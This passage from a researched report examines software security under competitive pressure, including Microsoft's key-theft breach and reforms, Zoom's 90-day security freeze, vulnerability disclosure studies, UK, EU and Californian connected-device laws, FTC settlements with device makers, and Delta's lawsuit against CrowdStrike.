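The stolen key should have worked only for personal accounts. But customers had asked for one place to look up the keys for both personal and business accounts, and Microsoft had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, the stolen key could open almost any mailbox in the service. The State Department discovered the intrusion with a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

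The Board concluded that the breach was preventable, that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate", and that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

The Board did not find that a product race caused the breach. The consumer login system was more than 20 years old, so a rush into cloud computing can't explain its original design. Stopping key replacement protected customers from outages, which they notice at once, but left them exposed to a danger they could not see. Gaynor and colleagues suspected a similar preference for visible quality in hospitals.

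Competition in the cloud also can't be the whole explanation, because Google, Amazon and Oracle were in the same market and had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt much of its login system after hackers attacked it and dozens of other companies in 2009. The Board linked those hackers to the 2023 group. The 2009 attack seems to have led to lasting reform at Google, but the Board learned about all three rivals' systems mainly from the companies themselves.

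### Microsoft's second reform

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. A month after the Board published its findings, Microsoft promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to put security ahead of all other features, and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work on the initiative by April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

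That is an enormous effort, but Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas it had halted development in 2002. The company was also rushing to add AI to them.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve that have made significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If there are still 28, ten are in none of these groups. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations, and that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications.

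These are Microsoft's own figures, and they count protections in place, not attacks prevented. Removing unused applications should help, because they give intruders more ways in. But in July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, that the company's first patches had not fully fixed. The attacks show that customers were still exposed, but they don't prove the reform failed, because SharePoint contains a lot of old code.

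An outside check would be difficult even with Microsoft's help. The 2003 bulletins covered software that customers had to patch themselves. Cloud companies can repair their services without telling anyone, and the Board found that they did not always publish CVEs for such flaws. Microsoft began doing so for critical cloud flaws in June 2024, so its CVE count could rise simply because it discloses more. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, which removed the most obvious body to conduct a follow-up review.

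### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom, which makes software for video meetings, was smaller than Microsoft and had less of a hold on its customers. When the coronavirus pandemic closed offices and schools, Zoom's daily users rose from 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, by the company's count. Strangers began disrupting meetings that had no password. Researchers and journalists also found that the iPhone app sent data to Facebook, and that the company could decrypt calls despite its "end-to-end" encryption.

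On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that the company would stop adding features for 90 days and have its engineers work on security and privacy, Gadgets 360 reported. Zoom had already removed the Facebook code, according to Arizona State University's *April 1, 2020* (2020). Within about two weeks it had turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free users, according to Calderon-Serrano's *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report* (2020). A waiting room keeps people out of a meeting until the host admits them. Zoom (2020) announced stronger encryption on 22 April.

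Some of these problems came more from growth than from haste. Zoom had designed its product mainly for companies whose technical staff could choose the settings, and schoolteachers suddenly had to choose them without such help. Millions of new users also gave researchers more reason to look for flaws, and many of the flaws they found had been there for years.

One earlier flaw is better evidence that competition affected security. In 2018 Zoom secretly installed a small web server on Mac computers so that Apple's Safari browser would open meetings without asking the user's permission. A hostile website could use the server to put someone into a meeting with their camera on. When a researcher exposed this in July 2019, Zoom at first defended the server as a way to let people join with one click, which it said was the main thing that set its product apart. By Harris's account, Microsoft had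 protected its single login for a similar reason.

Zoom's freeze shows that a company doesn't need to dominate its market to pause new features for security work. Its customers could switch to Microsoft, Google or Cisco in minutes, and New York City's schools told teachers in early April to stop using Zoom. But the pause may have hurt Zoom unusually little, because it was gaining customers faster than it could add computers to serve them. Three months without new features might have done much more harm to a competitor that was losing users. There is also no before-and-after count of Zoom's flaws, not even one as imperfect as the count of Microsoft's bulletins, so the evidence for safer defaults is stronger than the evidence for better code.

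The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020, four months after the freeze ended. It accused the company of misleading users about its encryption since at least 2016, storing some recorded meetings unencrypted for up to 60 days, and bypassing a protection in the Safari browser. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave nothing to affected customers. But the settlement required Zoom to check every software update for security flaws before release and undergo an outside assessment every two years, and these requirements would continue after public attention had moved on.

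## Laws, liability and forced disclosure

Zoom's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the company duties that outlasted the scandal over its meetings. Such duties were rare for most of the history of software. A firm that rushed out a vulnerable program might lose some customers, but it seldom had to compensate anyone, so other people bore much of the losses. Researchers, lawmakers and courts have since tried several ways to shift those losses back to the seller.

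### Why software sellers rarely paid

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. Software licences usually restrict it by supplying the program "as is" and limiting damages to its price. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software and found afterwards that a bug had made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court still upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the program.

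Victims who never bought the product have not agreed to a licence, but the economic loss rule limits their claims. Under this rule, American and British courts generally award damages for negligence only if somebody suffered an injury or damage to property. If attackers use hijacked cameras to take an online shop offline for a day and it loses $100,000 in sales, the shop usually can't recover the money from the cameras' maker, because nobody was hurt and none of its property was damaged.

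The cause is also hard to prove. A person whose data was stolen from several companies can rarely show which theft led to a fraud. The software's maker can also blame the criminal, or a customer who ignored a patch for six months, as many Apache web server users did.

### Publishing the flaw

A researcher who reports a flaw privately can press the vendor to fix it by threatening to publish it, but can't force a fix. Publication embarrasses the vendor and warns its customers, though it also alerts attackers to the flaw.

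*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that public disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching a flaw each day, half of such flaws would be patched within 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be patched within 28 days.

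This result may depend on the statistical model. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the study's data from 2001 to 2003. In a simple comparison, privately reported flaws were patched sooner than public ones, perhaps because researchers tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concludes that patches for private flaws took 35% longer.

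That conclusion seems to misread the post's own figures. The model estimates how likely a patch is to appear at any moment, so its positive result for private reports means patches came sooner, not later. By the same figures, privately reported flaws were patched sooner in 2001 and 2002, and publicly disclosed ones in 2003. The model explains little of the variation in patch times, so it neither refutes nor confirms the original study.

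Many researchers now give vendors a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, normally allows 90 days. In 2022 it published results for 376 flaws from the previous three years. Vendors had fixed 93% of them, and the average time to a fix had fallen to 52 days in 2021, from about 80 days three years earlier. Large vendors can therefore usually meet such a deadline, but we can't tell how fast they would have been without one, because Project Zero gave everyone the same terms. In 2025 the team also began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details, so that customers and companies reusing the code would know to expect a fix.

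Laws may have a similar effect. Temizkan and colleagues found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure, and concluded that suitable regulation could improve vendors' behaviour. But public concern about security can produce both new laws and faster patches, so the association is weak evidence that any particular rule speeds up patching.

### Three laws for connected products

After Mirai, lawmakers began setting minimum standards for devices.

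| Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | In force since January 2020 | Reasonable security features, such as a different password for each device |
| UK product security regime | In force since 29 April 2024 | No universal or easily guessed default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period of security updates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Reports of exploited flaws to the authorities, then secure defaults and free security updates, normally for at least five years |

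California's law accepts a device that either has a unique password or makes its owner choose a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so the owner of a hijacked camera can't sue under it.

British manufacturers and importers face larger penalties on paper. The government can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 for each day a breach continues, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for Britain's technology ministry. But the system relies on manufacturers to declare their own products compliant. Retailers must check that the declaration exists, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*.

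The British rules cover only three of the 13 recommendations in an earlier government code, a gap that critics point out in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*. The rules also require manufacturers to announce how long a product will receive updates, but set no minimum. A manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short period, although buyers can compare it with a rival's. The consumer group Which? wants legal minimums for different types of product.

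The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers most software as well as devices. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These reports go to officials, so they don't put the same public pressure on a vendor as a researcher's deadline. From December 2027, the Act will also ban companies from putting a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. This duty affects product races most directly, because a firm that finds such a flaw just before launch will have to fix it first, even if a rival is about to release. It may also give a hurried firm a reason not to look for flaws, although the Act requires testing too.

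Since June 2025, a separate EU rule has required manufacturers that provide updates for a phone model to keep them available for at least five years after they stop selling it. The words "if they provide" in the regulation leave room to argue that a manufacturer could supply none. Security updates must arrive within four months of the release of the underlying code. That limit is loose, since even Samsung's slowest update schedule had an average delay of 62 days.

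### What the surveys found

Consultants at Copper Horse have checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular consumer devices give security researchers a way to report flaws. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give these results:

| Year | Makers that accept reports |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
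| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The large rise in 2024 coincides with the British law, but the longer trend is less clear. The share grew by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025. It fell in 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their list of companies, so the later growth may understate how much established firms improved. The makers added in 2025 also lowered the share, since only 16 of those 68 (24%) accepted reports, compared with 183 of the 423 already on the list (43%).

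A narrower measure gives better evidence that the law had an effect. Britain also requires companies to tell researchers when to expect a reply. The share of makers that both accept reports and give some timetable more than doubled in 2024, then rose from about 21% to 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British law.

Checks of popular products in shops show a faster change, and not only in Britain:

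| Shops in | Makers accepting reports, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73% | 86% |
| Other European countries | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

American shops improved most, although the United States has no national law like Britain's. A company that writes a policy for British customers can use it everywhere, so the law may have helped Americans too. But the researchers also changed how many makers they checked in each shop, and some samples were small. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 makers accepted reports, compared with nine of 15 at Amazon UK. Online marketplaces carry many little-known brands, and Walmart's website listed a vehicle tracker with no brand, which leaves security researchers with nobody to contact.

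Business customers seem to have achieved more without a law. Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 companies selling connected devices to businesses accepted reports, even though the British rules cover only consumer products. The government was still working on a voluntary code for business devices in April 2026, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026). These sellers may be larger and more experienced than the makers of cheap cameras, but their customers are also more likely to employ people who ask about security before buying, which fits the idea that competition improves what customers can judge.

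### Default passwords before and after

Mirai spread through default passwords, so the British ban on them should be the easiest rule to test. A survey by DSIT's contractors in the months before the law provides a rough baseline: 17 of 33 manufacturers said all their products already met the password rule. Those 33 were probably better prepared than the rest of the 394 manufacturers the contractors had identified, because some refused to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. A separate search of public information on 70 companies found that 32 were at least partly compliant.

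There appears to be no comparable "after" figure. The testing company SafeShark failed 92 of the 124 products it checked over two years, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. SafeShark has a commercial interest in finding failures, and its results don't separate weak passwords from missing information. Only a quarter of the product websites it checked gave an end date for security support, so many products may have failed because of missing information.

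Attackers still exploit default passwords. MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* describes Masjesu, a recent botnet that uses them along with outdated firmware. This doesn't show that the British law failed. The devices could come from other countries, and Australia introduced similar rules only in March 2026. They could also be old, since a ban on new sales leaves millions of older devices in people's homes.

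Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is responsible for the connected-product rules, according to its guidance, *Regulations*. The enforcement actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 concern building materials, toys and foaming soap, but no connected devices. Officials may have persuaded companies to comply without formal action. Still, a manufacturer deciding whether to delay a launch has seen little sign that breaking the rules would be expensive.

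These surveys measure compliance, not the number of vulnerabilities. A reporting policy can even increase the number of CVEs, because researchers who find flaws now have somewhere to report them. A unique password removes one of the most common ways into a device without changing the rest of its code. Compliance could reduce exposure or have no effect on it, depending on whether companies act on the reports they receive.

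### The FTC and device makers

American regulators began acting against individual companies before any of these laws existed. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a statute about software to act.

In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against the phone maker HTC, which had modified Android in ways that let malicious apps bypass the system's permissions. According to the FTC, HTC had not trained its engineers adequately or tested the software for security, and had no process for receiving reports of flaws. The settlement required HTC to patch its phones and undergo outside assessments for 20 years.

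ASUS sold routers whose default username and password were both "admin". In 2014 hackers used flaws in the routers to reach more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS agreed to 20 years of audits in a 2016 settlement. Four years later, German researchers found that it was the only one of seven router makers with no built-in passwords in its firmware. The settlement may have helped, but one company is too small a sample to tell. ASUS routers were still being compromised in 2025, when the security firm GreyNoise found that intruders had taken lasting control of nearly 9,000 of them.

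D-Link contested the FTC's 2017 lawsuit over routers and cameras with fixed passwords and other well-known flaws. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim that year because the FTC had not identified any customer who had been harmed. The two sides settled the rest in 2019. D-Link agreed to plan for likely attacks, test its software before release, supply automatic updates and undergo outside assessments for ten years.

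None of the three companies paid a fine. The orders required much the same steps that Microsoft had adopted after worms attacked its software, and made it harder for each company to skip those steps before a launch. But the FTC described a lack of training and testing in these cases, not a race with a competitor, and its orders did not bind the companies' rivals.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

A large customer might overcome the barriers that stop ordinary buyers from suing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. It puts its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT.

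Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the airline try to prove gross negligence, or extreme carelessness, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Contractual limits on damages often don't protect a company that was grossly negligent. Delta had already dropped its product liability claim, and the judge cut back its fraud claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

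The contract could still limit how much Delta recovers. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be limited to a few million dollars. A $5 million limit would be 1% of Delta's net loss. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by Security Management, said that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer could win and still spend more on the case than it recovered. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, blaming the airline's own negligence for the number of cancellations, which shows how hard it can be to separate the seller's share of a loss from the customer's.

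The case concerns a failed update, not a vulnerability that an attacker exploited. CrowdStrike also had a security reason to release updates quickly, because it uses them to block new kinds of attack. A ruling for Delta would encourage testing, but it would not show that competition had made CrowdStrike rush.

### Liability by statute

The European Union has removed some of these barriers for individuals. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes either of these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. A company can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and it can't use its licence to avoid liability.

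The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, and businesses can't claim. The online shop that lost $100,000 in sales would still get no compensation under it, nor would an airline in Delta's position. The directive therefore does little about the externality in attacks like Mirai's, where most victims were companies with ordinary commercial losses.

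In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration called for a broader US law that would stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting those that followed secure development practices. Congress has not passed such a law. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan to make the government's software suppliers submit evidence of how they develop their products.

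### What moves executives

Legal penalties can slow a race only if the people who set release dates care about them. For *Secure Coding in Organisations*, Ryan (2024) interviewed 21 developers, managers and consultants about what makes senior executives invest in secure software. They named client expectations, breaches at other companies, regulation and personal consequences, and one summed these up as money or jail time.

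Several participants described regulation as effective. One, who inspects companies before takeovers, said that the best-run security programmes usually existed because a regulator required them. Another said that warehouses got fire escapes once insuring a building without them became too expensive, but that insecure code had not yet cost companies enough to be worth fixing.

The threat of prison for executives is mostly hypothetical. In late 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought civil fraud charges against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, which Russian hackers had breached. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. One of Ryan's interviewees doubted that even holding executives personally responsible would work, because a wealthy executive can resign after a breach.

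One interviewee warned that if regulators made companies slow down and certify their software, a competitor from an unregulated country could take all their customers. A rule that binds every seller in a market avoids part of this problem, which is why the British and European laws cover imports, but it can't protect a European company that competes for customers in Asia.

These are the opinions of 21 people whom Ryan chose for their knowledge, not to represent the industry. Many were developers describing what they believed their bosses cared about. Their accounts explain how regulation could influence a release decision, but they don't measure how often it does.

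### Small firms and volunteers

Compliance has fixed costs, and like the fixed costs of patching, they weigh most on firms that sell few devices. Of the manufacturers that answered DSIT's questions about preparing for the British law, 68% had taken legal advice and 52% had used outside testing or planned to. Some feared having to scrap stock they could not make compliant. Some small firms may leave the market, and the loss of competitors could itself affect security.

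However, industry representatives strongly supported a minimum standard, and most manufacturers found the three requirements simple, except for stating how long they would provide updates. A common standard also helps a careful small firm, because cheaper rivals can no longer undercut it by using one password for every device. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

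Open-source developers had a more serious objection to that Act. Groups such as the Python Software Foundation feared that early drafts could make people who gave code away liable for products that others built from it. The final version exempts non-commercial projects, and foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties and don't face fines. A company that sells a product containing a library such as Log4j is responsible for the security of the whole product, though volunteers may still get many questions from companies that need to document their code.

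### Box-ticking

A company can technically comply with a rule and gain little security. Tefal's product manuals contained a link for reporting vulnerabilities, but when Panesar and colleagues tried it in 2025, the page no longer existed. The security contact file for Life360, which makes the Tile tracker, had expired almost three years earlier. A reporting policy also doesn't always protect the researchers who follow it. In 2018 a researcher followed York council's published procedure to report that its recycling app exposed users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence.

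Some evasion is deliberate. One of Ryan's participants described an organisation with carefully audited protections for sensitive customer data, where staff also kept the data in a secret spreadsheet at senior managers' request because it was easier to use. Others described security training that consisted of signing a statement that they had read a document.

Even so, several participants thought compliance was better than nothing, since an audit at least gets people talking about security. Compliance is also harder to fake with some rules than with others. Anyone can buy two cameras and check whether they have the same password, but checking whether a company keeps its promise to follow good development practices takes an inspector who knows what to look for. Inspectors could also test cameras directly, count how many still have known flaws a year after a patch comes out, and repeat the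 test as each new duty takes effect. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027, so there is still time to collect the baseline figures that Britain largely lacks.
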